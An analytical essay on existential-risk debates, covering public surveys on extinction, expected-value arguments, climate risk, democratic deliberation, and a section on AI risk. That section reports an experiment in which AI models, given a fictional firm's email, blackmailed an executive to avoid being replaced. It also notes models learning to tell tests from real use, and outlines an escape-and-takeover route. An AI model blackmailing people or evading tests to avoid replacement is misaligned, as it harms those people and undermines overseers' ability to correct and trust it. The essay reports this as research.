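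These longtermists need not be total utilitarians. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) treat concern for future generations as related to utilitarianism and effective altruism but distinct from both. People with this concern also do not seem to care about the future at the expense of strangers alive today. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes earlier findings that they show more moral concern for present-day outgroups than other people do.

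Milder concern is even more common. Law and Syropoulos (2026) report in *New study* that most Americans of either party say they care about people who will live centuries from now but seldom mention it, so each may underestimate how much others care. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports wide support across the English-speaking world for the principles behind "legal longtermism", the view that law should help the long-term future go well. It leaves open whether people elsewhere agree.

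*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,619 people in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Participants rated twelve moral principles about future generations. Principles about avoiding harm and ensuring the world's survival received consistently high support. Support for a fair distribution between generations varied more and was relatively weak in Japan. This suggests that the field's concern with survival is the part of intergenerational ethics most widely shared across countries.

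However, the participants tended to rate nearly every principle as good, and approving of a principle on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. The researchers also described three policies (higher taxes to limit climate change, higher taxes to repair public finances, and bans on developing dangerous technologies such as some forms of AI) and asked which principles would be persuasive reasons for each. Appeals to survival persuaded people in all three cases, but people who endorsed a principle did not necessarily accept the policy.

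Two other international studies provide only limited evidence that the public shares the field's values. *Cross-cultural evidence for temporal pessimism about climate change harm*, with 108,946 participants, found that people expect climate change to harm future generations more than it harms people today. People can expect this harm without wanting to pay to prevent it. *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries* (Syropoulos, 2025) reports that short psychological exercises can widen people's concern to include future generations, so their earlier answers may not have been very settled. Action is harder to change than attitudes, and *Responsibility to future generations* found that strengthening people's sense of responsibility had only a small effect on donations.

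### Concern and priority

Public support for preventing extinction depends a good deal on what other priorities people are asked to consider. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and nearly 63 per cent agreed. The median participant thought that 11 per cent of the world's income should go to this work and guessed that 2 per cent already did. Eleven per cent would be trillions of dollars a year, so few participants can have meant it as a budget.

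The researchers then asked a different group of 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth by average rank, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.7, the largest for any issue and more than the roughly 2.3 expected if people had ranked the issues at random. Answers must therefore have clustered towards the two ends of the list, with some people ranking extinction at or near the top and more ranking it near the bottom.

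Probability explains part of the gap between the two results. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, but said the chance would have to reach 30 per cent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the corresponding figures were 15 and 40 per cent. Among the Americans, 71 per cent gave a required chance higher than their own estimate. Since 63 per cent had also agreed that preventing extinction should be the top priority, at least a third of the group must have given conflicting answers.

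In a study of 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues trained some participants to calculate expected value, the field's own style of argument. Most of those trained passed the practice tests, but the trained group gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did. Perhaps they could not apply the method to a new subject, or perhaps they were already reasoning in roughly this way. Their priorities may also have rested on something other than probabilities and stakes, such as a special duty to people who are suffering now.

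Even direct comparisons give unstable results. In an experiment in January 2023, untrained Americans leaned slightly towards preventing extinction over five ordinary concerns, scoring 0.54 on a scale from −3 to 3. Two months later, in the training experiment, the untrained group leaned the other way on a very similar question, scoring −0.68. The difference may be because the January participants had just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. Neither sixth place out of eight nor first place should therefore be treated as the public's true view.

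These studies did not measure fear of AI in particular. Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general, and some questions named advanced AI as one possible cause alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. They point out that naming a single cause might produce different answers. Their participants answered between 2022 and early 2024, before many of the AI systems now in use existed.

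### What nobody has asked

The critics' best-supported claim is that few people accept the whole techno-utopian package. Accepting it means holding all three beliefs, including strong longtermism, so if a quarter of a sample are longtermists of any kind, at most a quarter can accept the package. The true share is presumably much lower, because strong longtermism is more demanding than the ordinary kind. But most participants thought that adding a happy person improved the world, so the public does not seem to object to the idea that future people matter. Participants disagreed with total utilitarians about how much the number of people counts.

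Cremer and Kemp also suspected that many people would reject the idea that potential lives matter morally as much as existing ones. None of these experiments tested that, since participants never had to choose between creating one person and saving another. Nor did anyone ask whether a billion peaceful years without major technological progress would be a catastrophe, the implication of Bostrom's definition that the critics found most peculiar. None of this work tested the general public's views on transhumanism.

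The defenders can say that most people surveyed want extinction prevented and believe it can be. But in Coleman and colleagues' American and Chinese samples, only about two thirds said extinction within a century would be bad. Fewer than a tenth called it good, and the rest thought it neither good nor bad. Concern about extinction is widespread, but the surveys do not show a public mandate to put preventing it ahead of hospitals and schools.

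Most of the evidence comes from Americans who answer online questionnaires for small payments. Schubert and colleagues put Parfit's comparison to the general public only in Britain and the United States. The seven-country survey covered more of the world, but its participants in emerging economies were disproportionately young and urban. Subsistence farmers without internet access could not have taken part, though they would be among the first to go hungry in a nuclear winter. None of the participants spent a weekend hearing evidence and arguing with people who disagreed, as members of a citizens' assembly do. Since answers can shift with a single sentence of framing, they might shift again after that kind of deliberation.

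## Whether the field ranks dangers correctly

People who agree that extinction is worth preventing still have to decide which danger to work on first. One ranking comes from *The Precipice*, where Ord estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He gives one in ten for AI, about one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. AI usually stays at or near the top when effective altruists also consider how tractable and neglected each danger is.

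To count something as an existential risk, a researcher has to describe how it could kill everyone or ruin the future for good. Cremer and Kemp think this requirement favours the hazards about which least is known. Climate scientists have enough data to rule out many of the worst scenarios, but researchers have no comparable data for ruling out scenarios about superintelligent machines. In *The Precipice*, Ord himself calls the argument about AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

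Some simple arithmetic shows how ignorance can raise a hazard's rank. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 10,000, and gives her remaining 10 per cent to a chance of one in ten. Her overall estimate is

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 1 per cent,

and nearly all of it comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. If new data ruled that view out, her estimate would fall a hundredfold. She isn't making a mistake, because knowing little about a danger is no reason to feel safe from it. But if a hazard ranks high mainly because nobody understands it, the best first step may be to pay for research.

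Researchers also rely on poor estimates for hazards other than AI. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and found that researchers often repeat figures from weak studies when better ones exist. A widely cited estimate for supervolcanoes, for example, is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Two estimates of the chance that risky influenza research would start a pandemic used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates.

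### Bostrom's multiplication

Expected value also requires a figure for what is at stake, and Bostrom's 2013 paper contains the field's most famous example. He suggests that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10<sup>54</sup> years of life, mostly in simulated minds, which is 10<sup>52</sup> lives of a hundred years each. He allows this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Then he asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The calculation has three steps:

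1. One per cent of 10<sup>52</sup> lives is 10<sup>50</sup> lives in expectation.
2. The reduction in risk is 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−20</sup>.
3. The policy therefore saves 10<sup>50</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives in expectation.

Bostrom gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>. Readers in the forum thread *Help me understand this expected value calculation* worked out that this figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The correct product supports his conclusion even more strongly, but it is odd that a calculation can be wrong by that much and still lead to the same recommendation. Cremer and Kemp mistakenly report the 10<sup>54</sup> life-years as people, which makes the population a hundred times too large.

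The same paper also gives a lower estimate, which Bostrom calls conservative. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, then saves 10<sup>8</sup> lives. The multiplication is right this time, but the estimate assumes that humanity would otherwise last the whole billion years.

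### How long the future lasts

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total utilitarian's values but disputes the rest of the calculation. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to last a billion years. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of doing so, it would need an average risk of about two in a million per century, whereas Ord puts the risk this century at one in six. A policy that makes this century safer does not by itself reduce the risk in later centuries.

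Another of Thorstad's papers, *High risk, low reward*, works through a simple model that originated with Ord. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*, so at a risk of 20 per cent it is worth five centuries. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*. Its value is

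*f* × *r* × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

The policy's value doesn't depend on the level of risk, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. That is still an enormous benefit, but it is about ten million times smaller than a billion years of human life.

In Bostrom's conservative scenario, a constant risk of 20 per cent per century reduces the expected number of future lives from 10<sup>16</sup> to four billion. The expected number is about 10<sup>11</sup> if the risk is 1 per cent, and about 10<sup>12</sup> if it is 0.1 per cent.

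Changes of this size can reorder causes. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to remove 1 per cent of the risk of extinction from biological threats. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, while Thorstad takes about $100 as a benchmark for the best global health charities. He recalculated the cost with a risk of extinction from all causes in every century:

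| What the money achieves | 1% total risk per century | 20% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Less biological risk in every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Less biological risk in this century only | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Biosecurity does better than the charities only in the top left cell. These figures count only outbreaks that end humanity, so they do not affect Shulman and Thornley's argument that protection against an ordinary pandemic pays for itself.

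Defenders can escape the result if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis: risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, and one in a million per century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about

0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 16,000 centuries

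of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. The ranking depends almost entirely on whether humanity will become safe and stay safe, and nobody can observe that. *High risk, low reward* argues that the hypothesis is not well supported.

A forum post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that one needn't be confident of lasting safety to place a high value on preventing extinction. If lasting safety has a 10 per cent chance of being possible, and humanity would then have a 10 per cent chance of reaching it, that value falls only a hundredfold, which hardly matters when 10<sup>52</sup> lives are at stake. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Thorstad's constant-risk model settles the question, because the model's low values depend on near-certainty that lasting safety will never come.

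But the reply also relies again on small chances of vast rewards. Its author suggests that even 10<sup>500</sup> future people might be an underestimate, and that the expected value may be infinite. One commenter answered that if one decision has infinite expected value, so do all the others, and expected value can't be used to rank them. Another pointed out that donors would now have to accept a longer argument, in which some powerful technology has a real chance of removing all other dangers. Many people who worry about extinction don't believe that.

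Population matters as well as time. In most rich countries, birth rates are too low to replace the population, and demographers expect the world's population to begin shrinking by about 2100. Thorstad cites projections that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born if birth rates everywhere settled at about 1.66 children per woman. With 30 billion future people, Bostrom's 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction in risk would save 300 of them, compared with a hundred million under his own assumptions. Projections of birth rates over many centuries are speculative too.

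Thorstad reports work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that a war or famine in the coming decades could permanently reduce the number of future people. The loss might be within a factor of ten or a hundred of the loss from extinction. If so, the field cannot dismiss survivable catastrophes as far less important than extinction.

### One eruption, two methods

A list of hazards also presents each danger as if it struck alone. A moderate volcanic eruption beside a narrow strait through which container ships, oil tankers and undersea cables all pass would score almost nothing on a list of existential hazards, because it would put too little material into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests around the world. Ord's list includes supervolcanoes, which might put up enough to do so.

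Cremer and Kemp prefer to break risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, as disaster researchers and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change do. For this eruption, the hazard is the ash, along with any landslides and waves. The exposure consists of the ships, ports and cables within reach. The vulnerability is that there are few other routes and that importing countries store little food and fuel. The response includes closed airspace, emergency rationing and bans on food exports. An export ban that protects one country's supply can cause hunger in another, usually a poorer one, so the response may do more damage than the ash.

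This could change a ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a supereruption has a one in 200 chance of happening in a century and a one in 50 chance of leading to global catastrophe if it does. Suppose a moderate eruption at a critical strait has a one in ten chance of happening and a one in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. Each then contributes a one in 10,000 chance of global catastrophe in a century, although only the supereruption would appear on the list.

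The one in 1,000 figure is as speculative as much of what the critics dislike in the literature on AI, because a damaged strait has never brought down the world economy. Breaking a risk into four parts makes the assumptions visible but doesn't supply the missing evidence. The main advantage of this approach is that it supports measures that would help in several disasters. Spare cables and larger food stocks would also be useful after a nuclear war or a solar storm, so a government can pay for them without knowing which disaster will come first.

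A list of dangers also tends to miss how they interact. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might hold down temperatures for decades and look fairly safe. But if an eruption or a war then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. Cremer and Kemp use this example to argue that "is this an existential risk?" is a naive question. They would ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time.

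### Climate change as the test

Climate change is the best test of the two methods because their conclusions about it differ most. In August 2022 Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of global warming. They proposed a research programme on extreme warming, mass deaths and how famine, war, disease and extreme weather could make one another worse, though they did not claim that extinction was likely. They cited a projection that, with fairly high emissions, about two billion people could be living by 2070 in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. About 30 million people lived in such places at the time.

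In *Climate Change and Longtermism*, a report of more than 400 pages, John Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction from climate change and struggled to get the figure above one in 100,000. He thinks engineered pandemics and AI are far more dangerous.

Halstead and Kemp's team disagree most clearly about food and how societies cope with shocks. Halstead argues that warming will not destroy the global food system and that mild changes in climate could not topple modern societies. Kemp and his colleagues worry about several shocks at once, such as harvest failures in more than one major producing region during a war. Halstead says that he covers such indirect effects at several points and that a fuller treatment of cascading shocks would not change his conclusions. He also complains that Kemp's paper ignores research on whether climate models assume implausibly heavy use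 of coal.

Halstead's critics point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes cascading risks seriously, although he says he rarely departs from its findings. They also object that he did not discuss or cite earlier papers on climate change as a catastrophic risk. He defends dividing the subject into direct and indirect risks by arguing that every risk must be one or the other. That is true, but the division doesn't show how large the indirect risks are. His critics have given no estimate of their own to compare with his.

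Later findings support each side on a different point. The United Nations Environment Programme projected in November 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, though a change of method explains part of the fall. This projection supports Halstead's doubts about scenarios with very high emissions. The *Global Tipping Points Report* of October 2025 concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing the point at which they die back on a large scale, which supports the view that some severe and lasting damage begins at modest levels of warming. Neither finding is an estimate of the chance that civilisation will collapse.

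Both sides are probably largely right about the question they chose. Halstead asked how likely warming is to cause extinction, and found no good reason to think the chance is more than remote. Kemp and his colleagues asked whether researchers understand the worst cases well enough, and showed that they don't. A government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions would need to know about both, and about all the harm that falls short of catastrophe.

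The dispute matters less to the field's ranking than its intensity suggests. If Halstead's figure were a hundred times too low, the true risk would be one in 1,000, which is what Ord assumed. Ord's estimate for AI would still be a hundred times higher, so the order at the top of his list depends mainly on whether that estimate is anywhere near right.

### What has changed for AI

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp had good grounds for calling that figure speculative. The argument concerned machines that nobody had built, and experts disagreed strongly about it. Ord's estimate also drew on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which Cremer and Kemp considered a doubtful guide to existential risk. They also complained that the main books treated AI as a single hazard, although the proposed routes to disaster differ and some are much less direct than others.

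In the best-known route, an AI system would have to work on its own for long periods, pursue something its developers did not want, escape their control, and have the means to kill or permanently subdue everyone. Researchers can now study the first three steps experimentally. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had not instructed it to blackmail anyone, but they had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so nobody can infer from this how often a model would behave that way in ordinary work.

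The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, notes that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result harder to trust.

This evidence has greatly weakened the 2021 objection. The claim that an AI system can act against its developers' wishes is no longer speculative. The experiments do not show that such a system could defeat every attempt to stop it, or how it would kill eight billion people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a route to existential catastrophe that requires no AI rebellion, but this is also an argument about what might happen.

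Suppose the evidence raised the probability of each of the first two steps from 30 to 90 per cent. The probability of the whole sequence would rise ninefold, but if the last two steps together had a one in 1,000 chance, the total would still be only about eight in 10,000. To reach Ord's estimate of one in ten, the last two steps together would need a probability of about one in eight, and no experiment has established anything like that. Someone who accepts all the recent findings can therefore still reject his estimate, though even eight in 10,000 is close to his figures for nuclear war and climate change.

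The argument that AI safety is neglected has also weakened over the same period, because governments and large companies now employ people to work on it. By the field's own method, this should count against giving AI further priority.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some researchers think that ranking extinction from AI so highly is itself harmful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused too much on speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the complaint that talk of extinction diverts money and talent from problems such as biased software, and distracts regulators,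 academics and funders. It also notes that people concerned about extinction sometimes dispute that the resources are unequal.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this idea on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants remained more concerned about the present harms.

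The result counts against a simple form of the distraction hypothesis, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that such worries usually reinforce one another, and treats the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

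Another test of public messages supports this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. If warnings of extinction rarely move the public to act, they probably don't draw many ordinary people away from other campaigns.

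But the complaint that Bristow and colleagues describe is mainly about institutions. A survey participant can worry about two dangers at once, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both, and a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings. Legislators and foundation staff also encounter these arguments repeatedly over several years, often from people they know, while participants in an online experiment read only a few headlines. Budgets and laws could therefore change a great deal even if public attitudes stayed the same.

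To find out whether research on extinction has diverted money from work on present harms, one would need to know what donors would otherwise have funded. A billionaire who funds research on AI and extinction may have diverted nothing from the study of biased software if he would otherwise have bought malaria nets. Effects on policy are harder still to assess, because a single law can serve both causes. Bristow and colleagues found that the two camps support many of the same proposals. A requirement for independent inspection of AI systems, for instance, could expose discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. The distraction hypothesis would gain real support if researchers found officials dropping work on present harms to take up extinction, and documented the officials' stated reasons.

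## Whether democratic procedures improve decisions about catastrophe

Governments have to act on these dangers while researchers still disagree about them. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to have much more say in government decisions. They would put the field's policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies, in which citizens, usually chosen by lot, hear and discuss evidence and then make recommendations. A wider public would then have to approve the result.

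They take their definition of democracy from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. She defines it as rule by a large, cognitively diverse group, meaning people who think about problems in different ways. They have equal power to decide, and they deliberate before combining their preferences, for example by majority vote. Institutions can meet this standard to different degrees. A snap referendum skips the deliberation, and an advisory panel may deliberate but have no power to decide.

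In a reply to a letter about *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that deliberative democracy makes decisions fairer, improves collective judgement and provides safeguards. Cremer and Kemp make the same three arguments, and each needs its own support.

The argument from fairness is that people who would bear a risk have a right to help decide whether to run it, even if they are not good at estimating risks. A town can reasonably insist on voting on a new chemical plant although the company's engineers know more chemistry. Existential risks are harder to decide this way because they extend beyond any one electorate. If American voters approved a risky AI system after careful deliberation, people in other countries would bear the risk without having had a say. The right to decide also includes the right to decide badly, so anyone who cares mainly about survival will want to know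 whether citizens would decide well.

### A contest between programs

Landemore's argument that democratic procedures would improve these decisions is called "epistemic" because it concerns the quality of decisions. She thinks political problems are so varied and unpredictable that nobody can say in advance whose skills will be needed. A group whose members think differently is less likely to get stuck, and the easiest way to include more ways of thinking is to include more people. In their conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) call this last step "numbers trump ability" and acknowledge that nobody has yet proved it formally.

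The argument draws on a computer experiment by Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. It works as follows:

1. Arrange 2,000 points in a circle and give each a random value between 0 and 100. The points stand for possible solutions to a problem, and a higher value means a better solution.
2. Define a "problem solver" as a simple program with three different numbers between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. Take a solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 that starts at point 100. It checks point 101 and moves there if the value is higher. From wherever it now is, it checks the point four places ahead, then eleven, then one again. It stops when none of its three numbers leads to a higher value.
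3. Run all 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers from every starting point, and rank them by the average value they reach.
4. Let groups work as a relay. The first solver goes as far as it can, the next continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find an improvement.
5. Compare a group of the highest-ranked solvers with a group picked at random.

The random group did better in each version, as these averages over 50 trials show.

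| Version | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 10, numbers up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Groups of 20, numbers up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Groups of 10, numbers up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers tend to have similar numbers, so they get stuck in the same places. Members of a random group get stuck in different places, so one can often continue where another stops. They are also individually almost as good as the best solvers. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The gap between an epidemiologist and a randomly chosen citizen is presumably much wider on a question about how a virus spreads.

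### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that all solvers agree on which solutions are better and that one solution is best. No solver makes a solution worse, and none can reach the best solution from every starting point. Wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress. Finally, one solver has a higher average score than any other. Under these conditions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a still larger pool.

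*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that illustrates the logic. It can be pictured as a ladder whose four rungs are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Anna can climb from the first rung to the second and from the third to the fourth. Ben can climb only from the second to the third, and Carl only from the first to the second. Averaged over the four possible starting points, Anna scores 75 and the other two score 68.75 each, so Anna is the best. A team of identical Annas that starts at the bottom gets stuck on the second rung. If Ben joins, he takes the team to the third rung, and Anna takes it to the fourth.

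Carl also differs from Anna, but he adds nothing to her team because she can already do everything he can. Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having someone who can make progress where the others fail, and that "diversity" is a misleading name for this.

The mathematician Thompson had attacked the theorem earlier, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She pointed out that it is false as stated, because it needs an extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value. With that assumption added, she considers it trivial. If you pick fifty solvers from a pool of six by throwing a die, allowing repeats, your group will almost certainly include all six. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, you will almost certainly have fifty copies of the best solver. The first group contains the best solver and all the others, so it does better. The comparison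 needs an unlimited supply of clones, which an employer choosing among real applicants doesn't have.

Thompson also reran the experiment and got the same result, but disputed the explanation. If diversity caused the random group's success, the most diverse groups should do best. She built groups of ten with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributes the original result to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Her test is probably stronger evidence against the measure than against the idea that diversity helps. The measure compares numbers position by position, so it counts a solver with 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with 3, 1 and 2, although both can take the same steps.

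*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem against Thompson. It dismisses her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomisation matters to the debate over democracy. Landemore and Sakai answer the charge that the theorem is trivial by noting that any theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises and can still surprise people. They have a point, but a valid and surprising theorem may still not apply to a parliament.

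The theorem assumes that every solver ranks the solutions in the same way, which fits the dispute over existential risk particularly badly. Cremer and Kemp want more people involved largely because people disagree about which futures are good, so the theorem excludes the disagreement that motivates their proposal. The theorem is more relevant to their other recommendation, to bring a wider range of thinkers into the field. A team of philosophers studying how a damaged food system might fail has a common goal, and would probably gain from adding an agronomist. But Hong and Page warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust among their members, which their model leaves out.

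### When expertise counts

Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, repeated the experiment 1,000 times with groups of nine, and the random group beat the group of "best" solvers 97.6 per cent of the time. A real expert on livestock can judge more than one herd, but because the values are random, a solver that does best on one circle will probably do badly on the next. The researchers therefore think "luckiest" would be a better word than "best".

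The researchers therefore made the circle smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, as similar solutions often do in real life. Solvers who did well on one circle now tended to do well on others, and the groups of the best solvers outperformed the random groups. When they gave the solvers a wider range of numbers to draw on, the random groups won again. Mixed groups of experts and others did especially well if their members worked at the same time rather than in a relay.

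These changes make it hard to draw any general lesson about democracy. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise philosophers for using the model to compare democracy with rule by experts. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* finds that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. Cremer and Kemp overstated the case in 2021 when they wrote that accuracy gains from diversity "trump" gains from making individuals more accurate.

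Landemore and Sakai accept that one model is not enough. They searched 2,662 publications for variations on it and concluded that the results generally favour democratic deliberation but leave a place for experts. In their view, experts are most reliable when the probabilities are known, and ordinary citizens should have more power as uncertainty grows. Astronomers would then have the most say about the chance of an asteroid impact, and citizens would have more say about advanced AI.

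This division is attractive and fits the field's difficulty in estimating the danger from AI, but that uncertainty mainly gives us a reason to trust the experts less. It does not make anyone else more competent, and a large group can judge well only if its members are at least slightly competent on average.

### A hundred and one voters

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out how the reliability of a majority depends on that of its members. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether a proposed treaty would make nuclear war less likely. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, and each votes independently. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is the sum, for every *k* from 51 to 101, of

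C(101, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>101−*k*</sup>,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

If each of the 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, however, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time. Adding voters lowers that figure further, although it would raise it if each voter were right slightly more than half the time.

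Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. In the earlier example, each voter is right 55 per cent of the time. If 21 of them copy the same newspaper columnist, who is also right 55 per cent of the time, those 21 are all right or all wrong together, and the majority's accuracy drops from 84 to about 58 per cent. If 51 copy her, they form a majority by themselves, and the electorate's accuracy falls to hers, 55 per cent.

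Deliberation could improve or worsen the decision. Members of an assembly learn about the subject, which may raise a voter's chance of being right from 45 to 55 per cent. But they also hear the same witnesses and listen to one another, so they may all make the same mistake, and whoever picks the witnesses has some of the columnist's power.

Nobody knows whether the average person has a better than 50 per cent chance of being right about existential risk. Researchers can check people's track records on ordinary questions, but there are no past human extinctions to check against. Condorcet's calculation also does not apply to questions of value, such as how much freedom to give up for a little more safety, because they may have no right answer.

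### Famine, war and flood defences

The argument from safeguards requires much less of voters, because they only have to refuse extreme sacrifices and risks. Cremer and Kemp plausibly think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. They also expect voters not to tolerate risks that could kill a large part of the electorate, and cite the record of existing democracies as evidence.

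Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is that democracies prevent famines. The usual explanation, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that elections and a free press give a government a strong incentive not to let people starve in public. Cremer and Kemp concede that democracies have not prevented malnutrition, and Sen's explanation suggests that this is because chronic hunger kills gradually and gets less press coverage than a sudden famine. Voters can also punish a government after a famine but not after extinction, so they would have to act beforehand, on a danger that most of them have never seen.

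The record on war is less encouraging, since it is doubtful whether democracies fight less overall. Cremer and Kemp also cite research linking women's suffrage to fewer violent conflicts, and polls showing little support for using nuclear weapons. Yet elected governments in the United States, Britain and France built nuclear arsenals, and their voters have tolerated them for decades, so people can apparently oppose using a weapon and still accept the risk of keeping it.

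Caution about one danger can also increase another. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is far too risk-averse about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and take this as a sign that people do not neglect large risks. But a country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. A consistently cautious public will block some useful measures along with dangerous ones.

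In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. This may help explain how a programme like Shulman and Thornley's could pass a cost-benefit test and still attract little political support.

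The study covers one country and ordinary disasters, and it does not compare democracies with other regimes. A dictator also gets no electoral reward for building flood defences. The study does show that elections alone give politicians a poor incentive to prevent disasters, which is a reason to look for institutions to supplement elections.

### People who cannot vote yet

Voters who neglect preparation mostly harm themselves and their children. People born in 300 years have no vote, although they have more at stake in human survival than in almost any other political question. If people who bear a risk have a right to help decide on it, these future people seem to have that right too, but no electoral reform can give them a vote.

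The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four remedies in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). Governments could set up their own research institutions to study long-term effects. They could require posterity impact assessments, which would state how a new law is likely to affect future generations. They could convene futures assemblies of citizens drawn by lot and told to consider the interests of people not yet born. The most ambitious proposal is a separate house of the legislature for future generations.

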